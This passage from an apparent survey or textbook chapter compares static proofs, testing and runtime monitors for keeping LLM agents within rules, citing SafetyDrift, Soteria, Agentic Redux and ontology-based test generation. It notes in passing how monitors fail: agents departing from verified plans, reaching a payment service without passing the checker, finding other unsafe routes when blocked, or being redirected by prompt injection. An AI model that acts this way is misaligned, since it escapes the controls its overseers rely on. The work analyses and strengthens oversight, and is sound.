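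SafetyDrift shows how much leaving out the type of task can distort a model's predictions. Dhodapkar and Pishori recorded 357 runs of an agent based on Claude Sonnet, covering 40 tasks. They rated each step on five risk levels by the data the agent had read, the most powerful type of tool it had used and whether its actions were reversible. From the level "mild", the chance of a violation within five steps was 85 per cent in research and communication tasks but under 5 per cent in system administration and debugging. A single Markov chain for all tasks even gave "mild" a higher risk than "critical", because most "mild" steps came from the more dangerous types of task.

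They therefore fitted a separate chain to each kind of task. On 72 test runs the monitor caught 36 of 38 violations, on average 3.7 steps ahead, and flagged 4 of 34 safe runs. But the kind of task explains nearly all of this performance. Across the 357 runs, a rule that flagged all communication and data-handling tasks, and only those, would have caught 180 of 186 violations and flagged 20 of 171 safe runs. Those rates, 97 and 12 per cent, are about the same as the monitor's 95 and 12, and the rule could warn before the first step. The chain may still help to time an intervention, but these detection rates are not evidence that it does.

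The labels are also crude. An irreversible network action after the agent has read sensitive data counts as a violation even if the agent removed all private details from its email. That may partly explain why all 100 communication runs count as violations.

Engineers can test whether a chain fits its recordings. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) describes two tests. One compares the number of steps that successful runs took with the number the chain predicts. The other compares the chain with a second-order model, in which the next state depends on the last two states, by computing

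Δ = −2(ℓ₂ − ℓ₁) + 2(k₂ − k₁).

Here ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the log-likelihoods of the two models, which measure how well each fits the data, and k₁ and k₂ are their numbers of free parameters. A negative Δ means the better fit of the second-order model outweighs its extra parameters, so the simple chain should be rejected. On 15 artificial data sets in which the next state depended on the last two, the first test rejected none of the chains and the second rejected all 15. A chain can thus predict the length of runs correctly and still be wrong about what happens within them. The paper tests its method only on artificial traces.

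SafetyDrift's chain predicts an agent's next state from its current state alone, and a statistical test rejected this model in favour of one that uses the last two states. Using two states raised the accuracy of next-state predictions from 75.3 to 81.6 per cent, but the monitor's detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same. This is unsurprising if those rates depend mostly on the kind of task.

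### A different model or task

Providers replace language models often, so it matters whether probabilities learned from one model apply to the next. Dhodapkar and Pishori repeated some tasks with Claude Haiku and found that the chance of moving from "mild" straight to a violation was 11.6 per cent, compared with 11.9 per cent for Sonnet. The similarity is encouraging, but both models come from the same company, and Dhodapkar and Pishori say the sample of 19 Haiku runs is too small for statistical significance.

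Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, combined recordings of four language models on τ²-bench into one diagram of which actions can directly follow each action. The diagram could replay the runs of all four models, and they infer that the tools and tasks shape an agent's behaviour more than the model does. However, this kind of replay does not account for how often each move occurs. An agent that goes from Risky to Unsafe half the time has a far higher risk than one that does so 5 per cent of the time, but both fit the same diagram.

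Changing the task is at least as dangerous as changing the model. If an operator applied SafetyDrift's debugging chain to an agent that writes to clients, the monitor would classify nearly every state as harmless.

### Transitions too rare to record

Serious violations are usually rare, so recordings may not contain any. Suppose an engineer has recorded 30 visits to Risky in the three-state example. The chance that none of them led to Unsafe is 0.95³⁰, or about 21 per cent. In that case, TriCEGAR's model would contain no path to Unsafe and would put the risk at zero, because TriCEGAR leaves out any move that is not in the recordings.

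ProbGuard's smoothing would put the chance of that move at 1/33, or about 3 per cent. If the other estimates were accurate, the three-step risk from Risky would be about 4.3 per cent, still too low for a warning. Smoothing can also exaggerate the chance of moves that have never been observed. After only two visits to a state with three possible successors, it gives each successor that never occurred a probability of 20 per cent.

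An interval shows this uncertainty. With the method in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, 30 visits without a violation give a 95 per cent interval from 0.1 to 10.9 per cent for the probability of moving to Unsafe. The three-step risk could therefore be well below or well above the threshold, and the engineer would know that 30 visits are too few to tell which.

ProbGuard's experiments used 30 recorded runs per driving scenario or household task. Wang and Wei calculate that they would need 185 to 1,016 runs for driving, and 530 to about 100,000 for household tasks, to be 95 per cent confident that a forecast is within ten percentage points of the truth. They present the use of 30 runs as a practical test without a formal guarantee. Even the larger samples would protect only against estimation error, because the calculation assumes that the states contain the relevant history.

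Merely observing every move once can take many runs. Cho and colleagues show that

N ≥ (1/p) ln(r/δ)

independent runs are enough to observe all r moves with probability at least 1 − δ, if each occurs in at least a share p of runs. For a coding agent with 51 moves, p = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this gives 693 runs. If the rarest move occurred in one run out of 10,000, the figure would be about 69,300. Their own method then deletes most moves that occur only once in the recordings. That makes sense for a compact picture of normal behaviour, but in a safety model the deleted move could be the only violation on record.

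### Forecasts and verdicts

The trace of a single run is enough to check the clinic monitor's report that the agent emailed r71 without approval, but checking the 6.9 per cent forecast requires many visits to Risky and a count of how many led to Unsafe within three steps. Wang and Wei call ProbGuard's forecasts well calibrated, but they don't compare the predicted probabilities with observed frequencies in this way.

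A forecast depends on how the agent chooses its actions, whereas the proof that a gate prevents violations does not. The forecast holds only if the agent keeps choosing as it did in the recordings, and a prompt injection is an attempt to change those choices. If the recordings contain no attacks, the estimated probabilities are of little use for predicting what an agent will do under attack. A warning in the prompt also changes the agent's behaviour, so a chain learned from unwarned agents no longer describes what a warned agent will do next.

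A simple rule can sometimes give an early warning without a forecast. For the stove, an engineer could write a rule that sends the agent back to the kitchen after eight minutes. The rule needs no recordings and remains valid when the provider replaces the model. Forecasts are more useful where nobody can say in advance which situations lead to harm, as with a collision that depends on how other drivers behave.

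## Verification before deployment compared with checking at runtime

In static verification, engineers write a mathematical description of the system and prove, before it runs, that every run the description permits obeys a rule. Unlike a learned Markov model, this doesn't depend on recordings of the agent's past choices. Nobody can describe exactly what a language model will output, so the usual approach is to assume it may output anything and prove that the surrounding program enforces the rule regardless.

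### When the model may output anything

Model checking can provide such a proof. If the clinic's agent has one record and one recipient, three yes-or-no facts describe its situation: whether the recipient is verified, whether the record is approved, and whether the record has been sent. At every step, the language model may request any tool. A successful lookup verifies the recipient, a physician's consent approves the record, and a fax sends it. A model checker starts with all three answers set to "no" and follows every possible request.

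| Verified | Approved | Sent | Reachable without a gate | Reachable with a gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | yes | yes |
| yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| no | no | yes | yes | no |
| yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| no | yes | yes | yes | no |

Without a gate, the model checker finds a violation after one step, because the agent may begin by faxing the record. If the LLM may output anything and the program carries out whatever it outputs, the agent can break any rule that its tools allow it to break. A useful proof therefore requires the surrounding program to restrict the agent. With the gate, the system cannot reach the three states in which an unapproved record is disclosed or a record is disclosed to an unverified recipient.

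Like Ferrando's proof about gates, this result requires no assumptions about the model, so it will still hold for later versions. But we can infer little from it about whether the agent is useful, because an agent that looks up Osei forever and never sends the record stays within the permitted states.

The number of states grows quickly with the number of records. Twenty records have 2²⁰ combinations of approvals, more than a million. The clinic's rule treats each pair of record and recipient separately, so an engineer can prove it for one arbitrary pair instead of checking every combination. A daily limit on disclosures would link the pairs, and this shortcut would no longer work.

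A wrong description is a more serious problem. If the engineer leaves out the agent's ability to run scripts, for instance, the model checker will confirm that the agent obeys the rule even though a script can upload any record. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, lists inaccurate formal models among the weak points of verification for agents.

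### Proving a plan before the first tool call

Engineers can prove more about a task if the agent commits to a plan. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that has a language model write a plan for each request and tries to prove the plan correct before the agent calls any tool. A plan consists of states, tool calls that lead from one state to the next, and conditions that determine which branch to take.

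Each tool has a contract. Its precondition states what must be true of the inputs, and its postcondition states what will be true of the result. Further rules relate calls to each other. One rule for an airline's agent requires every cancellation to follow a check, on the same reservation, confirming that the passenger has not yet flown any part of the trip. Another normally limits cancellations to the first 24 hours after booking. Suppose the model proposes this plan:

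1. Look up the reservation.
2. Calculate h, the number of hours since the booking.
3. If h ≤ 24, cancel the reservation. Otherwise, refuse.

Soteria translates the plan into Dafny, a programming language with a verifier that tries to prove statements about a program for all possible inputs. The translation adds a log, which exists only within the proof, for each tool that the rules mention. At every end point of the plan, Dafny must prove that each entry in the cancellation log has an earlier, matching entry in the log of flight checks. The branch with h ≤ 24 has one cancellation and no flight check, so the proof fails. Soteria returns the error to the model, which revises the plan. The main experiments allowed up to eight retries.

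Dafny also checks that the plan satisfies every tool's precondition. Σ ∧ g must imply P, where Σ is everything known at some state, g is the condition of the chosen branch and P is the tool's precondition. A further check ensures that at least one branch always applies, so the plan can't get stuck. The branches h ≤ 24 and h > 24 cover every case, but a plan with the branches h < 24 and h > 24 would fail this check because neither applies at exactly 24 hours.

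The proof covers every result that the tools' contracts allow, so it holds for any value of h. It assumes that the agent follows the plan, so it does not cover every output of the language model, as the proof about the clinic's gate does.

Soteria's plans can't be verified before deployment, because a plan doesn't exist until a user makes a request, and in a conversation Soteria writes a new one at each turn. Engineers can prepare only the rules, the contracts and a library of sub-plans for standard procedures such as refunds in advance. In a test with GPT-5.4-mini, 65 of 68 plans passed verification when the model could use the library, compared with 38 of 60 when it had to write everything itself.

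### When the agent departs from the plan

In Soteria's normal mode, the agent sees the plan as a list of remaining steps but may call any tool. A runtime monitor therefore checks each proposed call against the rules and the whole history, and blocks violations. He et al. tested the components by adding them one at a time on 50 airline tasks from τ²-bench. "Success" in the table means the agent completed the task without breaking a rule.

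| Configuration | Violations, GPT-5.4-mini | Success | Violations, Gemini 3 Flash | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 13 | 44% | 27 | 32% |
| Verification added | 10 | 46% | 24 | 32% |
| Sub-plans added | 12 | 50% | 22 | 38% |
| Runtime monitor added | 0 | 60% | 0 | 62% |

Verification alone prevented few violations. Since nearly all plans passed verification in the separate test of sub-plans, most of the 12 violations that remained with GPT-5.4-mini probably occurred when the agent departed from a correct plan. The monitor stopped them without reducing the number of tasks the agent finished. With Gemini 3 Flash, for example, the agent completed 62 per cent of tasks both with and without the monitor, but without it the agent broke a rule in many of them.

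The experiment didn't test the same monitor without a verified plan, so it can't show how much the proofs contribute once a monitor is in place. As with Agent-C's perfect scores, the zero violation counts are expected, because the monitor enforces the same formulas that the researchers used to count violations. The researchers corrected some formulas and added missing ones while auditing the results.

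The plans may matter more for usefulness than for safety. On τ²-bench's retail tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 90.4 per cent of cases with Soteria and 46.5 per cent without any guardrail. The unguarded agent often collected the necessary information and then transferred the customer to a human instead of making the exchange. A plan that names the next step helps with this problem even if nobody has verified it.

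The advantage is less certain for smaller models. In five runs on the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini and at most three retries, Soteria averaged 50.8 per cent and AgentSpec 48.0, with overlapping confidence intervals. Planning was also expensive. In the main experiment with that model, an airline task cost 12.5 cents with Soteria and 3.1 cents without guardrails.

Soteria has a strict mode that permits only the calls in a fully verified plan. The plan's proof then applies to everything the agent does through its tools, as long as the contracts are accurate. However, strict mode makes the agent less flexible. If a customer asks the agent to cancel one reservation and look up another, strict mode can block the harmless lookup because it isn't in the plan.

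Some rules require a later action, such as reading a file back after writing it. Dafny can prove that every successful path through a plan includes this step, but a gate cannot guarantee that a running agent will take it. The agent may still stop before that step, so Soteria, like VIGIL, also checks for unmet obligations when the task ends.

### Are guarantees for whole tasks possible?

Dantas and colleagues claim that no system gives formally grounded safety guarantees for an agent's plan at the level of the whole task. They searched for studies in May 2026, then did a smaller, targeted search up to the end of August. Soteria is a counterexample if a guarantee means that the agent will obey the formal rules throughout the task. It proves that whole plans obey the rules, under stated assumptions about the tools, and if the agent leaves the plan, its monitor checks each call against the full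 history.

The claim is more defensible if "task-level" includes completing the task. Dantas and colleagues measure enforcement by the share of tasks that an agent completes both correctly and within the rules. Soteria's proofs rule out dead ends in the plan but don't establish that it does what the customer wanted. Between 12 and 40 per cent of attempts at the airline tasks failed, depending on the model.

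The survey shows why it is important to measure safe task completion. In one study on τ-bench, a system blocked 94 per cent of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agent completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks safely and correctly, because it found other unsafe ways to do them. Dantas and colleagues call this loss of task success the "verifier tax". Soteria's success rates on the airline and retail tasks are much higher, at 35 to 90 per cent, but they come from a later version of the benchmark and a different system, so verified plans may explain only part of the difference.

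Plans that a model writes at runtime can also be open-ended. Soteria rejects any plan with a loop, but provides an instruction for repeating an action over a list. An agent that must keep searching until it finds the cause of a fault has no such list, so its work would be hard to express as a finite plan. Dafny may also fail to find a proof for a correct plan, in which case Soteria continues with the best partly verified plan and relies on the monitor for the rest.

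Translating the rules causes further errors. On one benchmark in the survey, language models translated descriptions into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, and only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of the translations had the right meaning. He and colleagues used a model to draft their rules and then checked the drafts by hand, which took a few hours for each benchmark, but they still found wrongly encoded rules later. This supports the survey's view that specification is the bottleneck. However, Dantas and colleagues give seven of their nine main claims the lowest grade of certainty, because each rests on only one or two studies.

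### From an ontology to roles and invariants

An engineer can prove once that the component which approves changes never approves a forbidden one, instead of proving each plan safe. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) does this for an architecture called Agentic Redux. An expert writes an ontology of the work to be done, and a language model derives the agents' roles and the system's rules from it.

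The ontology extends Basic Formal Ontology (BFO), which supplies general categories for specialised ontologies in medicine and other fields. Three of its categories matter most here. An *independent continuant* is a thing with its own qualities and relations, such as a patient. A *process*, such as sending a patient's record, happens to such a thing over time. A *role* is a property that a thing has because of outside circumstances and could lose without ceasing to exist, such as being a company's employee.

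To derive the roles, the language model lists every process and the parts of the system's state that the process reads or writes, which Sterling calls its footprint. It groups processes with similar footprints and gives each group to one role. In the clinic, the result might be:

| Role | Process | Footprint |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts agent | Verify a recipient | Directory, list of verified recipients |
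| Physician | Approve a release | Patient record, list of approvals |
| Dispatch agent | Send a record | Patient record, address, list of disclosures |

Each agent receives only the state in its footprint, so the contacts agent never receives a patient record. This limits the damage a confused or manipulated agent can do.

The rules are invariants, statements that must always be true of the system's state. They come from the policies in the ontology and the preconditions of its processes. The clinic's precondition for sending a record becomes the invariant "every entry in the list of disclosures has an approved record and a verified recipient". This invariant depends on three lists that belong to different roles, so no single agent can check it. Sterling calls such invariants cross-cutting.

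Sterling developed the architecture for billing rules on drug tests in Arizona, where a cross-cutting invariant can affect whether a test is covered. Insurance covers up to three of the more precise laboratory tests in 90 days for a patient who has been abstinent for over 90 days, and one every seven days for a patient within 30 days of a positive test. In the paper's example, David has a negative precise test on 23 March. On 26 March a simpler test detects opioids, and his provider orders another precise test. The positive result moves him to the stricter category, so the insurer won't pay for a precise test three days after the last one. A billing agent still using his earlier category would tell him that he was covered.

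The language model can leave out an invariant. To catch this, Sterling recommends following the patient, or whatever the ontology is mainly about, through every stage and looking for forbidden changes that no invariant blocks.

Once the invariants exist as program code, the ontology is no longer needed, and no reasoner consults it during a run. Agentic Redux still keeps some of the benefit of class axioms. The clinic's invariant applies to the list of disclosures, whichever tool adds to it, so it would cover a new messaging tool without mentioning it, provided that the tool's code adds every message containing a record to the list.

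### Two agents and a $100,000 budget

In Agentic Redux, agents can only propose changes. A central component, the meta-agent, sees the whole state and is the only part of the system that may change it. Despite its name, the meta-agent is an ordinary deterministic program. It handles one proposal at a time:

1. It calculates the candidate state, which is the state that would exist if it approved the proposal.
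2. It checks the invariants on the candidate state in a fixed order. Each check returns "pass", "reject" or "escalate".
3. If all checks return "pass", the candidate becomes the new state. Otherwise the state doesn't change, and after "escalate" the proposal goes to a human.
4. It adds one entry to a log.

Sterling illustrates the need for a central component with a budget of $100,000. Agent A may spend $45,000 or nothing, and agent B may spend $60,000 or nothing. If each agent sees only its own spending, both purchases appear to be within budget, so both agents buy and the total reaches $105,000. Database researchers call this kind of error write skew.

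With the meta-agent, the invariant is "total spending ≤ $100,000", and the proposals arrive one after the other:

| Order of proposals | Proposal | Candidate total | Decision | Total afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A before B | A: $45,000 | $45,000 | approved | $45,000 |
| | B: $60,000 | $105,000 | rejected | $45,000 |
| B before A | B: $60,000 | $60,000 | approved | $60,000 |
| | A: $45,000 | $105,000 | rejected | $60,000 |

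The budget is safe in either order, but the order determines which purchase goes ahead. The invariant does not favour B's purchase, even if B's is urgent and A's could wait.

### What the two theorems prove

Theorem 1 states that if the initial state satisfies all invariants, so does every state the system can reach. Sterling collects everything unpredictable in a sequence ω, which contains the language models' outputs, the results of outside tools, the clock readings and the order in which agents make their proposals. The theorem holds for every ω, so it covers every possible behaviour of the agents.

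The proof is an induction like Ferrando's for gates, but it uses invariants on states instead of rules on sequences. At each step, either the state doesn't change or the meta-agent replaces it with a candidate that has passed every check, so the invariants still hold whatever ω contains. Ferrando has to assume that the system handles decisions and effects one at a time, whereas Agentic Redux builds this into the architecture.

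The theorem is a static result about the meta-agent. It doesn't show before deployment that B's proposal is acceptable, because that depends on what A has already spent, so the meta-agent has to judge each proposal at runtime. The theorem also holds for a system whose meta-agent rejects every proposal.

By Theorem 2, every decision adds exactly one entry to the log, nothing else adds any, and earlier entries never change. An entry contains the time, the proposed action, the decision and, for a refusal, the first invariant that failed. The formal definition leaves out the resulting state, but the same state, action and time always produce the same candidate state. An auditor who has the initial state can therefore replay the approved actions to reconstruct every later state.

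According to Sterling, a language model generated about 90 per cent of the appendix of formal proofs, after extensive prompting and several rounds of correction. The induction for Theorem 1 is short enough for a reader to check by hand. The proofs apply to a formal model of the architecture, written in the typed lambda calculus, a small mathematical programming language. The published code could still contain errors, so Sterling advises running each agent inside a further layer of runtime checks. The paper supports the design with proofs and working code rather than measurements of how agents perform in it.

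### Faithful enforcement of a wrong rule

Suppose the engineer misreads the budget policy and writes "no single payment may exceed $100,000". Both purchases satisfy this invariant, so the meta-agent approves them and the total reaches $105,000. Theorem 1 still holds, and the log correctly records two approvals. Sterling excludes badly specified invariants from the guarantee.

An invariant can also be too strict in ways that are hard to foresee. The clinic's invariant requires every record in the list of disclosures to be approved. Suppose the agent has faxed r17 with permission, and the physician later withdraws the approval to prevent further disclosures. The list in the candidate state then contains an unapproved record, so the meta-agent rejects the withdrawal. The temporal formula ◆approved(r17) avoids this problem because it requires only an earlier approval. To express the same rule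 as an invariant, the engineer has to store with each disclosure the approval that permitted it.

The guarantee covers only effects that pass through the meta-agent. If agent B can also reach the bank's payment service directly, it can spend $60,000 without submitting a proposal. The recorded total would stay at $45,000 and still satisfy the invariant.

People can break the invariants too. When the meta-agent escalates a proposal, a human "counsellor" may approve it even if it violates a rule, and the extended theorem covers only approvals that respect the invariants. An override can also block later, unrelated proposals. If the counsellor lets B spend $60,000 after A has spent $45,000, the total exceeds the limit. The meta-agent checks all invariants on every proposal, so it would then refuse even a change of address until someone brought the total down. Sterling leaves this kind of repair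 to the software around the architecture.

### Tests generated from an ontology

An ontology can also help engineers decide what to test. Tuan and Sanyal use an ontology's regulations, business measures and permitted actions to generate test scenarios for agents in finance, insurance and healthcare. For example, if a regulation requires a report on transactions above $10,000, the generator produces cases just below and just above that amount. A language model judges the agent's responses. Passing results are statistical evidence about the agent, because the tests cover only the scenarios that somebody ran.

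The pilot study compared four ways of having a language model write scenarios. Each method produced three suites of 30 scenarios for each of five combinations of industry and country, for a total of 1,800 scenarios. The main measure was how many items on a list of 125 regulatory requirements the scenarios tested. The researchers compiled this list from laws and other primary sources rather than from the ontology, so the ontology method had no built-in advantage.

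| Information given to the model | Requirements covered | Comparison with ontology, corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's role and industry only | 41% | 0.243 |
| Invented personas and scenario types | 33.1% | 0.0006 |
| Text passages retrieved from the ontology | 45% | 1.0 |
| Structured ontology | 48.3% | – |

The ontology clearly outperformed the personas, and the same pattern appeared with two other families of language models. Its lead over the other two methods was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. One of those methods, retrieved passages, drew on the same content without the formal structure, so the study provides no good evidence that the structure itself improves coverage.

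Coverage is also only an indirect measure of whether tests find faults. Tuan and Sanyal planted 25 faults, such as wrong thresholds, in agents. The ontology-based suites exposed 40 per cent of them, while the other three methods exposed 48 to 57 per cent. With so few faults, this ranking may be due to chance, but the results give no reason to expect an ontology to improve fault detection.

Tuan and Sanyal propose to issue a certificate based on such tests. An agent that passes at least 95 per cent of its scenarios gets approval, and one that passes between 80 and 95 per cent needs a human decision. The scenarios should cover at least 95 per cent of the applicable regulations, about twice the best method's average. Even an agent that passes all 30 of 30 independent tests could still fail up to 9.5 per cent of the time, according to the calculation used for SecureGARD, and that figure applies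 only to situations like those tested.

Tests can nevertheless reveal errors in the assumptions behind a formal check. Tuan and Sanyal describe an agent that screened new customers at a Vietnamese bank. The bank ran it in shadow mode, meaning that it worked on real cases but its decisions had no effect. It handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list. The simulation tests then showed that the cause was a rule for writing Vietnamese names in the Latin alphabet, which had dropped the diacritical marks.

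A gate that blocked every customer with a match would not have helped, because the faulty rule produced no match. A proof about that gate would still have been valid. The account is brief and covers one deployment, so it can't show how often tests find such faults.

### Comparing the three methods

Tuan and Sanyal arrange methods of verification on a scale of five levels, from simulation at the bottom to theorem proving at the top, with runtime monitoring in the middle. Soteria's results argue against a single scale. Its runtime monitor stopped violations that remained after Dafny had verified the plans, because the proofs assumed that the agent would follow them. The methods differ in what they cover and in what they assume:

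| | Static proof | Testing | Runtime checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs covered | Every run that the description or plan permits | The scenarios that somebody tried | The run in progress |
| Main assumptions | The description, contracts and rules are accurate; for a plan, the agent follows it | The scenarios resemble real use and the judge is reliable | Every relevant action reaches the checker, and the grounding and rules are correct |
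| Timing | Before deployment for a gate; before the first tool call for a plan | Before deployment and after each change | Before each action for a gate, afterwards for a passive monitor |
| Cost | Expert work on the description and rules; model calls for each new plan | Running and judging many scenarios | A delay at each check, and some blocked harmless actions |
| After a new tool | Extend the description or write a contract, then repeat the affected proofs | Write new scenarios | Extend the grounding and perhaps the rules |
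| After a model update | A proof that allows any output still holds | Repeat the tests | The same trace gets the same verdict, but the agent may trigger more or fewer blocks |
| Typical failure | A valid proof about a wrong description or rule | A fault that no scenario triggers | A harmful action that the grounding misses, or an agent that cannot recover from a refusal |

The rows on new tools and model updates matter because agents change often. Tuan and Sanyal tie each certificate to one version of the agent's code, language model and ontology, so replacing any of them invalidates the certificate. If the clinic's provider releases a new model every month, the clinic has to repeat its tests each time. The proof about its gate remains valid, but it does not show how many referrals the new model will complete.

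A new tool requires work under all three methods. If nobody classifies the clinic's new messaging tool as a disclosure, the gate cannot stop its messages. The old proof still holds for the old description and the old tests still pass, so neither reveals the mistake. A test that tries to send an unapproved record through the new tool would reveal it, but only if someone thinks to write that test.
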